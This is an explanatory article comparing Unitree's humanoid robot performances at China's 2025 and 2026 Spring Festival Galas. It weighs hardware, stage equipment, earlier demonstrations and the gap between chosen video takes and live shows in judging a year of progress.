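# From the 2025 yangko dance to the 2026 kung fu routine: what Unitree's two gala performances show about a year of progress

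## The two performances, move by move

The Spring Festival Gala is a variety show that China's state broadcaster, China Media Group, airs on the eve of the Lunar New Year. Chinese families have watched it since 1983, according to *2025 Spring Festival Gala* (2025), a notice from CGTN, the broadcaster's international channel. At the gala on 28 January 2025, sixteen humanoid robots built by Unitree Robotics danced the yangko, a northern Chinese folk dance. On 16 February 2026, two dozen smaller Unitree humanoids performed a kung fu routine in which they did backflips, vaulted over tables and changed formation while running. News outlets have since compared the two acts to show how far humanoid robots came in a year.

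Wang Xingxing founded Unitree (宇树科技) in Hangzhou, in eastern China, in 2016. The company began with four-legged robots, then released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023 and the smaller G1 in 2024. Unitree states in its share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which it counts as the most of any maker. In August 2026, it became the first humanoid robot maker to list on China's domestic stock market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

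Unitree Robotics first appeared at the gala on 11 February 2021, for the Year of the Ox, when 24 of its A1 robot dogs performed in ox costumes with the entertainers Andy Lau, Wang Yibo and Guan Xiaotong. The 2025 yangko was the company's second appearance and the 2026 kung fu routine its third. Some coverage wrongly described the 2026 appearance as its third in a row.

### YangBOT, 2025

Yangko is a festival dance with bright costumes, a strong beat, and handkerchiefs or fans. TechNode (2025) reported that the film director Zhang Yimou staged the robot version, titled YangBOT, with Unitree and the Xinjiang Arts Institute. Sixteen H1 robots, which Unitree nicknamed Fuxi, performed with sixteen human dancers. Yang (2025) reported in *Chinese robotics giant vows to make robots dependable household assistants* that the robots wore the floral cotton-padded jackets of China's northeast and that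 the act spread quickly on social media.

Most viewers remember the handkerchiefs, which the robots spun, threw into the air and got back. In *Behind China's humanoid robot dance* (Zhao, 2025), a Unitree representative explains that two motors sit at the end of the arm. One keeps the cloth spinning at high speed, and the other sends it out and retracts it. By that description, the "catch" is closer to reeling the cloth in than to grabbing it out of the air with a hand.

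Jiang Lei, chief scientist of a state-backed humanoid robot centre, thought the handkerchiefs were not especially difficult. He told the newspaper Global Times that he was more impressed by how the robots kept their balance while swinging their arms widely and moving their legs, and by how sixteen of them kept formation in time with the music (倪, 杨 and colleagues, 2025, *人形机器人扭秧歌,数千无人机放烟花,外媒点赞中国春晚高科技元素*). A wide arm swing shifts the body's weight and twists the trunk, so the legs have to correct for it at every beat. These corrections are part of why the dance looks like a slightly stiff shuffle.

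The robots walked to their new places between figures, each using a laser scanner to work out where it stood. Rehearsals took three months, and the team had to deal with gaps in the stage floor.

### WuBOT, 2026

The title of the second act replaces the yangko with *wu*, the Chinese word for "martial". The act's theme was a martial arts school of the future, and the robots performed with young pupils of the Tagou Martial Arts School in Henan province. Deep News' *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder* (2026) includes an account of the staging by Chi Yuhan, who directed the gala's technical arts team. Robots and children sparred with staffs. The robots also held the horse stance (a low, wide-legged squat), swung nunchaku, and did drunken boxing, a style in which the fighter lurches as if about to fall. One robot fell and sprang back up, and Wang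 and Chi both describe the fall as scripted.

The best source for the numbers is Wang, who spoke to the Chinese outlet 36Kr on the night of the show. In Cheng's English version, *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, he gives 16 robots for 2025 and 24 G1s for 2026. TechEBlog's *Unitree Robot 2026 Chinese New Year Spring Festival Gala* (2026) reports "a few hundred" G1s, which is too high by a factor of about ten. The Standard's *Unitree seeks to raise 42 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports "over a dozen", which is true but suggests about half the actual number. The 24 do not include the H2, a later full-size model, which closed the act as a "Sword Grandmaster" and gave the fist-and-palm salute with a young performer. An H2 also appeared as the Monkey King at the gala's second venue in Yiwu, in heavy armour and riding on robot dogs, but that was a separate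 item.

| | YangBOT | WuBOT |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 January 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| Robot model | H1 | G1, with the H2 in a closing role |
| Number of robots | 16 | 24 G1s, plus the H2 |
| Human partners | 16 dancers | Pupils of the Tagou Martial Arts School |
| Moves | Yangko steps with wide arm swings; spinning, throwing and retrieving handkerchiefs | Flips, table vaults, a wall backflip, spinning kicks, staff sparring, drunken boxing |
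| Props | Handkerchiefs | Staffs, nunchaku, a sword for the H2 |
| Changes of formation | Walking | Running |
| Preparation | Three months | From November, so about three months |

As the last row shows, Unitree had roughly the same time to prepare each act, so longer rehearsal is a poor explanation for the difference. The work was also similar. For WuBOT, Unitree and the directors went through martial arts techniques from around the world and picked several dozen. According to Wang, choosing the moves, arranging the story and fine-tuning the actions took most of the time. The preparation time doesn't include what Unitree had developed before each November, and the 2026 team had an extra year of that development to build on.

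### The moves that Unitree calls world firsts

The day after the show the company put out a statement, Unitree Robotics' *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), that claims five acrobatic firsts for humanoid robots:

- Continuous table-vaulting parkour. Parkour is the sport of running over and around obstacles. The robots ran at tables and flipped over them one after another, so each run-up had to end at the right distance from the next table.
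- A launched aerial flip. A device on the stage threw the robot upward, and it somersaulted in the air and landed on its feet. Unitree gives a maximum height of more than 3 metres; Wang, in interviews, said 2 to 3.
- Continuous single-leg flips. The robot threw itself into a backflip off one leg, three times in a row, with no pause to recover in between. A poor landing would have spoiled the next take-off.
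- A two-step wall-assisted backflip. The robot took two steps up a wall, pushed off and turned over backwards. Early in preparation it could manage only one step, Wang said, and the team worked for a long time on the other.
- An "Airflare grand spin" of seven and a half turns. The airflare comes from breakdancing. The dancer, nearly upside down, swings the legs in a wide circle and hops from hand to hand as the body goes round. Unitree gave the name and the number of turns for the robot's version, and no further description.

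Unitree's claims of "firsts" are reasonable for a company to make but hard for anyone else to check. Some outlets attributed the claims to the company, including Live Science in *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* (2026), while CGTN (2026) repeated the list almost word for word as fact. Unitree's prospectus includes both gala acts in a table of the company's records, with a note that the company compiled them itself from industry information public at the time. A "first" in this sense means that Unitree knew of no earlier public example.

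The claims are also narrow, because each first depends on a qualifier (continuous, single-leg, two-step or launched). Unitree does not claim the first backflip by a humanoid. The same prospectus credits Atlas, the humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, with backflips and with clearing obstacles. TechNode (2026) reported that robots from the Chinese company Noetix did backflips and side flips in a comedy sketch at the same gala, on 12 square metres of stage. Some of Unitree's qualifiers mark a real increase in difficulty. Three flips in a row off one leg are much harder than one flip off two, because the robot pushes with only one leg and has no time to settle between flips. The "launched" record is different, because Unitree built a launcher for its own show and so had few competitors.

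### Balance, agility and control

People who say that the robots "got better" may mean several things, because a humanoid robot's movement depends on its motors, sensors and software. The robot is a set of rigid parts that meet at joints such as the hips, knees, ankles and shoulders. Each joint has a motor that turns it and a sensor, called an encoder, that measures its angle. A program called the controller reads the encoders and the robot's other sensors many times a second and sends each motor its next command. (Researchers who train controllers by machine learning usually call them policies.) The motors limit how hard and how fast the robot can move, while the controller determines whether its movements produce a kick or a fall.

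A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass (the average position of its weight) is above its support polygon (the area of floor its feet enclose). When the robot moves, its centre of mass constantly leaves that area, as a walking person's does, and the robot stays up by putting its next foot where it will catch the fall. The floor also affects balance. *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes four humanoids that danced for four minutes at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Their feet sank into the soft carpet, so both the support polygon and the height at which each foot landed differed from what the planned motion assumed. The robots finished without a failure because their control system kept adjusting their foot placement as they danced.

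Agility is the ability to change posture quickly and forcefully. In an unassisted backflip, for example, the legs have to supply all the height and spin before the feet leave the ground. Once in the air, the robot has nothing to push against, so it can only tuck to turn faster or stretch out to turn more slowly. Agility therefore depends heavily on the motors and how much weight they have to move, and a better controller cannot raise a motor's maximum force.

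Control means doing the intended movement at the intended place and time. A robot that lands a clean flip half a metre from its mark has shown balance and agility, but in a row of 24 everyone can see the mistake. Lian Yingying, a Unitree staff member, told China Media Group that the staff matched the moves to the music and the human performers to within a tenth of a second. A robot running at 4 metres per second, the top speed Unitree gives, covers 40 centimetres in that time, so a small timing error can also put it visibly out of place.

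The yangko required a good deal of balance, as Jiang pointed out, and a good deal of control to keep sixteen robots on one beat, but very little agility. WuBOT required all of these abilities at once. In the scripted fall, the robot lost its balance but kept control, since it went down on cue.

### Two broadcasts as a measurement

The day after the show, *2025 vs. 2026* (2026), from the broadcaster's own CGTN, contrasted the "slightly wobbly steps" of the handkerchief dance with a "striking transformation". Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) called the earlier routines "somewhat stiff" and treated the new ones as a sign of national momentum. Hong Liu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more guarded in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (2026), seeing an advance "from being movable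 to being stable" but noting that a stage is a controlled environment.

Progress is hard to measure by comparing the two galas because almost everything changed between them, including the robot, the routine, the stage equipment and the human partners. Unitree does not attribute the change to software alone. One of its engineers told 陈, 杨 and 马 (2026), in *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活*, that the company had upgraded its algorithms, hardware and wider system for WuBOT.

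The choice of routine complicates the comparison in a subtler way. In 2025 the directors and the company chose a folk dance, which gives a robot no occasion to do a backflip, whether or not it can. In 2026 they chose something harder. "We couldn't just dance again this year because we danced last year," Wang told 36Kr. Each act shows only the minimum its robots could do on that night and that stage, and the difference between two minimums doesn't measure how much the robots improved. If the H1s of January 2025 could already do much more than a yangko, the year's progress was smaller than the clips suggest.

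Television also limits what viewers can learn from the performances. Xinhua describes the 2026 gala as a live broadcast, but a director still chooses which camera the audience sees. Each act is a single run, so viewers can't tell from one success whether a routine works nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand.

None of this makes the comparison worthless. The flips happened, in front of an audience and with children a few metres away. But before anyone reads the pair of clips as a year's progress, there are seven checks to make, and they are best made in this order:

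1. Allow for the hardware and the stage. The G1 is about half a metre shorter than the H1, it had new hands, and a launcher supplied some of the height.
2. Find the real starting point, meaning what Unitree's robots could already do in January 2025 when nobody had asked them to dance.
3. Look at how a robot learns a single martial arts move, to see where the gains in balance and agility come from.
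4. Ask whether one controller can carry a robot through a whole routine, or whether engineers have to prepare a separate one for each trick.
5. Separate the running formations, which anyone can see, from the claim that the group was fully autonomous, which nobody can see.
6. Look for the falls that no one scripted, in 2025 and since.
7. Ask how much of a rehearsed stage routine carries over to useful work in places where no one has rehearsed.

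## Allowing for different robots and stage equipment

Unitree used different robots at the two galas. The H1s that danced the yangko in 2025 are as tall as a grown man, while the G1s that performed martial arts in 2026 are about the height of a nine-year-old. The G1s also had different joints, motors and hands, and they took off from a launcher for the highest flips. Some of what looks like better control in the 2026 clip comes from these changes, although a few of them made the robots' task harder.

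### The H1, the G1 and the H2

The table also includes the H2, the full-size robot that closed the 2026 act. Most of the figures come from Unitree's product pages for the H1, G1 and H2. The prices come from Zhao for the H1 and from the share prospectus of 宇树科技 (Unitree's Chinese name) for the G1. Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Holding a litre of water at the end of a one-metre stick takes about 10 N·m.

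| | H1 | G1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.80 m | 1.32 m | 1.82 m |
| Mass | About 47 kg | About 35 kg | About 70 kg |
| Joints per leg | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Joints per arm | 4 | 5, or 7 with the optional wrist | 7 |
| Joints in total | 18 in the arms and legs | 23 to 43 | 31 |
| Thigh plus calf | 0.80 m | 0.60 m | 1.05 m |
| Highest joint torque | 360 N·m | 90 N·m (basic), 120 N·m (EDU) | 360 N·m |
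| Price | About 650,000 yuan | From 85,000 yuan | On request |

Older reports give the G1's height as 1.27 metres, but Unitree's product page and a company brochure for the World Robot Conference (Unitree, 2026) both give 1.32 metres.

The joint counts explain some of the stiffness people noticed in the yangko. An H1 has a single joint at each ankle, which tips the foot up and down but cannot tilt it sideways. When the robot leans to one side, it has to correct from the hips or take a step. A G1's leg has a sixth joint that tilts the foot sideways, which matters a great deal when the robot takes off and lands on one foot. The G1's hips can also swing a leg up to 170 degrees out to the side, and its knees fold to 165 degrees. On the EDU version, which buyers can program, Unitree offers a waist that bends as well as twists. High kicks and drunken lurches need that range of motion. The largest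 G1 configuration has 43 joints, but 14 of them are in the fingers.

By Unitree's figures, the older robot has much stronger legs. The H1's knee can produce 360 N·m of torque, three times as much as the strongest joint of a G1 EDU. A bigger robot needs more torque, so a fairer comparison divides torque by the robot's weight and leg length, which gives about 1.0 for the H1, 0.6 for the G1 EDU and 0.5 for the H2. At a ratio of 1, a single joint could just hold up the robot's whole weight at the end of a horizontal bar as long as its leg. A good jump also depends on how well the motors keep producing torque as they speed up, which Unitree does not list. Still, nothing in the catalogue suggests that the G1 could flip because it had stronger legs for its size.

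The H1 also costs much more than the G1. Unitree's online shop offers the H1 at "below $90k", while the G1 starts at $13,500. At the yuan prices, sixteen H1s would cost more than 10 million yuan and 24 basic G1s about 2 million. The gala robots cost more than this because they had extra equipment, but the G1's lower price still makes it easier to fill a stage with robots and to risk breaking some in rehearsal.

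### What a smaller body changes

A body's resistance to turning is its rotational inertia, which depends on how much mass it has and how far that mass lies from the axis. For two bodies of similar shape, rotational inertia (*I*) is roughly proportional to mass (*m*) times height (*h*) squared:

*I* ∝ *m* × *h*²

This gives 47 × 1.80² ≈ 152 for the H1 and 35 × 1.32² ≈ 61 for the G1. The G1 therefore has about 40% of the H1's inertia, or 37% with the older height of 1.27 metres. To turn over at the same rate, it needs about 40% of the angular momentum, the amount of spin a robot has to build up before its feet leave the floor.

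The G1's smaller body is an advantage, but the catalogue model has only a third of the H1's peak knee torque for building up the spin. On those figures, its weaker motors cancel out that advantage.

For balance, being short is a handicap. A broom is easier to balance upright on a palm than a pencil is, because the broom topples more slowly. If a standing robot begins to lean and does nothing about it, the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time *T*:

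*T* = √(*l*/*g*)

Here *l* is the height of the robot's centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is halfway up the body, *T* is 0.30 seconds for the H1 and 0.26 seconds for the G1, so the G1 has about 14% less time to correct a fall. Losing 0.04 seconds is a modest handicap for a controller that sends new commands many times a second, but the 2026 software deserves some credit for working with less time.

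Falling does less damage to a small robot. An H1 that tips over from standing hits the floor with about 415 joules, and a G1 with about 225. Unitree could therefore let G1s fall more often while it worked on difficult moves. They did fall in rehearsal, and footage of one fall gave the directors the idea for the drunken boxing.

All of these figures are scaling estimates. They account for differences in the robots' size but not in their shape, and they leave out the change in inertia when a robot tucks in its arms and legs.

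### The G1s that Unitree modified

The robots on stage in 2026 were not standard G1s. Unitree Robotics calls them G1s in its statement on the show, but the basic model has no hands, and these robots had new ones. 勃潺 (2026), in *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术*, lists other equipment that Unitree named, including a lidar with 128 scanning lines and a second-generation energy management system. Unitree also told Live Science that it had made the limbs more robust and raised the power density of the main joint motors, which is their power relative to their size or weight.

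Neither account quantifies the upgrades, so the catalogue torque of 120 N·m is probably a lower limit for the gala robots, and the comparison with the H1 may be too favourable to the H1. A model name is also a weaker guide to a robot's performance than it seems. Unitree lists the H1's running speed as 3.3 metres per second on its product page, but reports in its company history that an H1 passed 10 metres per second in April 2026. It does not explain there what had changed in the robot.

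The energy system matters because even a good controller cannot complete a flip if the power fails during take-off. By a rough estimate, a flip briefly demands about seven times the robot's usual power. If a 35 kg robot crouches by 30 centimetres and then jumps hard enough to raise its body half a metre, its legs have to deliver about 275 joules in a fifth of a second, an average of about 1,400 watts. The G1's battery lasts about two hours in ordinary use, which implies an average draw of a little over 200 watts. According to Unitree's prospectus, the new system dealt with current surges of this kind.

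### The launcher and the stage

The robots leapt from a custom-built launching platform for their most spectacular flips, Wang told state television. He compared it to the equipment that human performers use for extreme moves. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), an English account of the interview, describes the launcher and the three single-leg backflips as if they were one trick. Unitree's statement lists them separately, so the robots probably did the single-leg flips without the launcher.

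A body that rises to a height *h* must leave the ground at a speed *v* of √(2*gh*), stays in the air for 2*v*/*g*, and lands with energy *mgh*. The next table applies these formulas to a 35 kg robot. The half-metre rise is an illustrative value for an unaided flip, not a measurement.

| | Body rises 0.5 m | Body rises 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at take-off and landing | 3.1 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| Time in the air | 0.64 s | 1.28 s |
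| Turning rate for one full flip | 1.6 turns per second | 0.8 turns per second |
| Energy to absorb at landing | About 170 J | About 690 J |

The launcher supplies the speed that the robot's legs would otherwise have to produce. It also makes the rotation easier in one respect, because a robot that stays in the air twice as long can turn half as fast.

However, the extra time gives small errors longer to grow. If the launcher pushes the robot sideways at 20 centimetres per second, the robot lands 13 centimetres off its mark after the low flip and 26 after the high one. An unwanted twist of 20 degrees per second turns the robot 13 degrees during the low flip and 26 during the high one. The robot can correct some of the twist by changing its posture, but it cannot steer back to its mark in the air.

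Landing is harder still. Suppose the robot touches down with straight legs and then sinks by 30 centimetres, half the length of its leg. Including that extra drop, it has to absorb about 275 joules after the low flip and 790 after the high one. If the knees did all the work, each would have to average about 65 N·m after the low flip and 190 N·m after the high one. The catalogue lists only 120 N·m, so in the high flip the hips, ankles, frame and any give in the floor must take a good share of the load. The stronger motors and limbs presumably helped. The launcher therefore deserves credit for the height of these flips, and the robot for landing upright and staying on its feet.

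How high the robots went is uncertain because the reports do not specify which part of the robot the heights refer to. Unitree gives a figure of more than 3 metres, and Wang gives 2 to 3. If "3 metres" is the height of an upright robot's head, the body rose only about 1.7 metres. By the same measure, "2 metres" means a rise of 0.7 metres, not much more than the unaided flip in the example. If the feet reached 3 metres, the robot landed with more than 1,000 joules of energy. If the launching platform was raised, the figures are even harder to interpret.

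Six months later, Unitree showed a robot that could jump high without a launcher. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) describes a new humanoid with 85-centimetre legs that jumps "two meters straight from the ground", after more than three months of development. An industry insider told the outlet that algorithms steadied the landing but that the jump also relied on the motor's explosive power. The height is ambiguous. Yicai puts the jump about 30 centimetres above the human record, which implies a record of 1.7 metres. That makes sense only for a jump onto a platform with the feet tucked up, because no human body rises that far from a standing start. But the new robot's legs supplied all of the height, while the G1s had help from a launcher.

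Geopolitechs argues that the gala stage gives robots every advantage, with a perfectly flat, high-friction floor, steady lighting and no weather. This is mostly right, though "perfectly flat" is an overstatement. The H1s had to cope with gaps in the floor in 2025, and Lian Yingying of Unitree spoke of changing stage terrain in 2026. The robots performed on a prepared indoor stage in both years, which may make both acts look easier than outdoor work but does little to explain why the second was so much more athletic.

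### Handkerchiefs and staffs

The 2025 handkerchief trick didn't require a hand, because two motors at the end of the H1's arm spun, threw and retrieved the handkerchief. Cloth is hard for robots to grasp because it folds and changes shape. Unitree's engineers avoided this problem with a mechanism that spins the cloth flat and retracts it to the same place each time. It was a good piece of stage machinery, and the robots had to operate it in time with the music.

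The G1s of 2026 held ordinary props. Unitree says their new hands could switch quickly between martial arts props and grip them firmly, and Geopolitechs reports that the robots caught and twirled sticks. According to CGTN, they also kept hold of their staffs while human partners applied force to them. They did this through compliant control, which lets the joints give way a little under an outside force. A child who tugs on a staff also pulls the robot off balance, so this part of the act tested the robots' legs as well as their hands.

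Unitree's robot hands differ greatly in dexterity. Its prospectus includes the Dex5-1, a one-kilogram hand with 20 joints and 94 touch sensors, and the Dex2/5, a 365-gram hand that closes into a fist in half a second. The Dex2/5 has ten joints, but its motors drive only two of them independently. Unitree's statement does not name the model used at the gala. The lighter hand would suit a robot that swings its arms hard, but that is a guess.

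EHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics appointed 2026 Spring Festival Gala partner* (2026) reports that the Dex5 can handle playing cards and solve a Rubik's Cube. Those tasks require the fingers to move separately and shift an object within the hand. Holding a staff is simpler because the fingers only have to close around a rigid rod whose thickness the engineers know in advance.

Catching is harder, mainly because of timing. If a hand takes half a second to close and a stick approaches at 2 metres per second, the hand has to start closing when the stick is still a metre away. Choreographers can fix that moment beforehand in a rehearsed routine, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether the robots tracked the sticks or relied on the script. The 2026 hands were a clear advance on a motorised handkerchief, since they gripped separate objects and held on under load. Neither act showed the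 finger skill needed to button a shirt or sort small parts.

### What the full-size H2 adds

Unitree's full-size robots can do acrobatics too, which suggests that the G1's small body is not the main reason it can. *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks* (Ngo, 2026) describes a video that Unitree released on 4 January 2026, six weeks before the gala. An H2 does backflips and flying kicks, strikes sandbags of 30 and 60 kilograms, and breaks a hanging watermelon with a full spinning kick before landing cleanly. It does this even though, by the same scaling rule as before, it has about one and a half times the rotational inertia of an H1 and nearly four times that of a G1. It also has the least torque of the three for its weight and leg length. An H1 had already done a standing backflip in March 2024.

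The video is weaker evidence about reliability, since a company can film a move many times and publish the best attempt. At the gala, Unitree kept the H2 to its sword routine and left the vaults and repeated flips to the G1s. Caution made sense because an H2 that tips over hits the floor with about 625 joules of energy, nearly three times as much as a G1, and there were children on the stage.

Some of the difference between the two clips comes from the equipment. The launcher accounts for the height of the highest flips, and the new hands let the robots use real staffs. Extra joints allowed looser, wider movements, and the G1's lower price probably helped Unitree put more robots on stage. The equipment doesn't explain the change from walking to running, because the H1 could already run and Unitree had it walk.

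The contributions of hardware and software are hardest to separate in the three single-leg flips. These benefit from the G1's sideways-tilting ankles and from stronger motors, but also from a controller that can set up the next take-off while still dealing with the last landing. Unitree attributed at least one new flip mainly to software. In March 2025, two months after the yangko, a G1 did a side flip, and the company told Live Science that it had mainly upgraded the robot's algorithm (*Watch this humanoid robot perform a side flip for the first time*).

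## Allowing for what Unitree's robots could already do in January 2025

Unitree's robots could do more in January 2025 than the yangko dance showed. An H1 had done a standing backflip on camera ten months earlier, and a video from that January showed a G1 running. But each video showed a single robot, and the dance is a better record of what sixteen could do together on live television. A fair comparison therefore needs two starting points, the best skill filmed by then and the best staged show.

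### What the robots had done before the dance

The H1 could dance long before the gala. On 1 March 2024, Unitree posted a video of an upgraded H1 walking at 3.3 metres per second, which the company said was a record for a full-size humanoid. According to New Atlas' *Unitree H1 humanoid breaks world speed record and tackles stairs*, the robot also danced, climbed stairs and did a standing jump. Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are running even faster now* compared the dance to a choreographed TikTok routine.

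The backflip video followed on 20 March, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robot's backflip is a leap forward for electric-powered humanoid machines*. The robot landed on its feet, but New Atlas noticed that it then made a small extra jump to steady itself. Unitree's record was for a humanoid with electric motors, as Boston Dynamics' Atlas had done backflips for years with hydraulic joints, which run on pressurised fluid.

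The extra jump is a good reason not to try the move at a gala. A robot that hops after landing needs clear floor around it, and the sixteen H1s shared their stage with sixteen dancers. A robot that was still steadying itself also couldn't have gone straight into a second flip.

Unitree released the smaller G1 on 13 May 2024. Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot* quotes the company as saying the robot could trot at more than 2 metres per second, and lists dancing among its abilities. The week after the 2025 gala, New Atlas' *Unitree's bipedal robot shows off slick moves alongside human dancers* described recent footage of a G1 running on rocky ground, down stairs and sideways on a slope. This is probably the walking and running video that heise online's *Unitree G1 robot puts on an exceptionally smooth dance performance* dates to January. The New Atlas article also mentions the H1's backflip, so a reader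 then could have known that the dance was well within the H1's abilities.

On 9 January 2025, Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* (2025) reported that Unitree had published movement data for the H1 and G1, including breakdancing and a drop kick. The company had converted recordings of people into joint movements within the robots' range, but had not checked whether the motors were strong enough or whether the robots would fall over. The data therefore show that a G1's joints can pass through the poses of a breakdance, but they aren't evidence that the robot could perform one or do other acrobatics.

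### The year between the galas

New skills appeared within weeks of the yangko. In late February 2025, the Hangzhou government's *Robot made by Hangzhou-based Unitree wows with kung fu moves* (2025) described a video of a G1 performing a series of kung fu strikes that ended with a spinning kick. *Unitree makes history again* (Lyu, 2025) reported the G1's side flip on 20 March. The next day, Unitree released a 54-second video in which a G1 did a kip-up, springing from its back to its feet. The robot also practised tai chi beside a person and recovered its balance after a kick from behind, according to *China's Unitree G1 becomes world's first humanoid robot to perform kip-up* (Anh and Ngo, 2025).

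Anh and Ngo also place the H1's backflip in March 2025, a year too late. This error makes the year's progress look larger because it moves the backflip from before the yangko to after it. Lyu gives the correct date, as does Unitree's caption to the side-flip video, which Wevolver's *World's First Side-Flipping Humanoid Robot* (2025) reproduces.

The first big test in front of an audience was a boxing tournament in Hangzhou on 25 May 2025, which state television broadcast live. Four G1s fought matches of three two-minute rounds, with one point for a hand strike and three for a leg strike (Qiao, 2025, *China's Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest*). People controlled the robots remotely. A robot that fell had to get up within eight seconds, a key part of the scoring according to TechNode (2025). On 22 September, Unitree announced an "Anti-Gravity" mode that it said made the G1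 much more stable during any sequence of moves. In the accompanying video, several people kick and push the robot (Robotic Gizmos).

On 18 December, six G1s danced behind the pop singer Wang Leehom at a concert in Chengdu and did Webster flips (forward somersaults off one leg, with the other swinging up behind) in unison, Newsgd reported. Some reports give 19 December, perhaps because the concerts ran from 18 to 21 December (The News International, *Singer performs with dancing robots at China concert*, 2025). Unitree's engineers had rehearsed repeatedly with the concert crew and recalibrated the robots (Hangzhou government, *Elon Musk calls Chinese humanoid robots concert performance 'impressive'*, 2025). The concert took place eight weeks before the kung fu routine, when preparations for the gala were already under way.

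| Date | Robots | What they did | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | One H1 | Fast walking, dancing, stairs, standing jump | Company video |
| 20 March 2024 | One H1 | Standing backflip | Company video |
| January 2025 | One G1 | Walking and running | Company video |
| **28 January 2025** | **Sixteen H1s** | **Yangko** | **Live gala** |
| By 26 February 2025 | One G1 | Kung fu strikes, spinning kick | Company video |
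| By 20 March 2025 | One G1 | Standing side flip | Company video |
| 21 March 2025 | One G1 | Kip-up, tai chi, recovery from a kick | Company video |
| 25 May 2025 | Four G1s | Boxing, with human operators | Live broadcast |
| 22 September 2025 | One G1 | Staying up, or getting up, after kicks and pushes | Company video |
| 18 December 2025 | Six G1s | Dance routine with Webster flips | Concert |
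| 4 January 2026 | One H2 | Backflips, flying kicks | Company video |
| **16 February 2026** | **24 G1s and an H2** | **Kung fu routine** | **Live gala** |

These are the dates when the public saw each skill, and Unitree's engineers may have achieved it earlier. The spinning kick, side flip and kip-up all appeared within eight weeks of the yangko, so Unitree had probably started work on some of them before the dance.

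### Which of the kung fu moves were new

The next table sorts the main moves of the 2026 act by when Unitree's humanoids first showed them.

| Move in the 2026 act | Closest earlier example | First shown |
|---|---|---|
| Running | G1, January 2025 | Before the 2025 gala |
| Backflip | H1, March 2024 | Before the 2025 gala |
| Spinning kick | G1, February 2025 | Between the galas |
| Kip-up after the scripted fall | G1, March 2025 | Between the galas |
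| Three single-leg flips in a row | One Webster flip per robot, December 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| Launched flip | Side flip without a launcher, March 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| Two-step wall backflip | Ordinary backflip, March 2024 | 16 February 2026 |
| Table vaults | None known | 16 February 2026 |
| Airflare | None known | 16 February 2026 |
| Running changes of formation | Walking changes of formation, January 2025 | 16 February 2026 |

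The last six rows rely largely on Unitree's list of world firsts, which is a safer guide here because the company knows what its own robots have demonstrated. The robots' use of staffs and nunchaku was probably new too, since it depended on hands that Unitree had only just developed.

Some of the new moves go much further beyond earlier ones than others do. A two-step wall backflip adds a difficult take-off to a somersault that an H1 could already do. The single-leg flips went backwards, unlike the Webster, and the robot did three in a row. The airflare, which the robot does on its hands, is further from anything in the earlier videos.

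### A chosen take and a live show

A video of one robot proves that its motors, body and controller can produce the move at least once. It says little about how often the move works, a caution that heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* also raises about a later G1 video. Suppose a robot lands a flip one time in ten. The chance of at least one good landing in *N* attempts is

1 − 0.9^*N*

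which comes to 96% for 30 attempts. An afternoon of filming would very probably produce a perfect clip of a robot that usually falls.

Unitree has occasionally said more about how it made its videos. It said the kip-up footage ran at normal speed with no AI-generated enhancement, which addresses the concern that it was faked. In its caption to the side-flip video, Unitree claimed "zero malfunctions/damage" during programming and filming, but it didn't give the number of attempts, and a robot can fall without being damaged.

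Luck is a much less likely explanation when several robots land the same move together. If each robot lands a flip with probability *p*, all *n* land it with probability *p*^*n*. Six robots that each succeed one time in ten would all land together about once in a million tries. For all six to have a 50% chance of landing together, each must succeed about 89% of the time. In a group of 24, each must succeed about 97% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent, but a slippery floor or a software fault could bring down several robots at once.

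A group performance also shows how much the robots vary, which a clip of one robot cannot. In *The Kung Fu of Machines*, Xiong cites a Chinese viewer who noticed that the robots took off together for the opening backflip of the 2026 act, but some landed while others were still in the air. They were back in unison by the next move, so each robot had evidently adjusted to a slightly different flight.

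A show cannot establish how the robots would do elsewhere. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics research centre in Shenzhen, told 陈, 杨 and 马 that a controlled setting and repeated tuning can raise a performance's success rate. The boxing matches are useful here because nobody could rehearse the opponent's punches. They tested whether a G1 could stay standing or get back up after being hit, but not whether it could choose its own moves, since people chose them.

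A video therefore tends to overstate what a robot can do, while a live act may understate it, because a public failure is more damaging. Stuff (2026) pointed out that one collapse would have thrown the whole kung fu routine into disarray. In 2025 Unitree had good reason to choose a routine that sixteen expensive robots could get through safely.

### How much of the leap remains

Comparing videos with videos gives the smaller estimate of progress. In March 2024, the H1 did one backflip and hopped to steady itself. In January 2026, the H2's flips and kicks were more varied, with at least one clean landing. Agility and balance clearly improved, but this took nearly two years, and nobody outside Unitree knows how much of the improvement came before the yangko dance.

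The change between the two shows is much bigger, and it did happen in about a year. The yangko may have been close to the limit of what Unitree could safely stage in January 2025, even if a single H1 could do more on camera. CGTN (2026) reports that the robots moved cautiously and needed human help to leave the stage. Eleven months later, six G1s did somersaults at a concert, and two months after that, two dozen ran and flipped around children.

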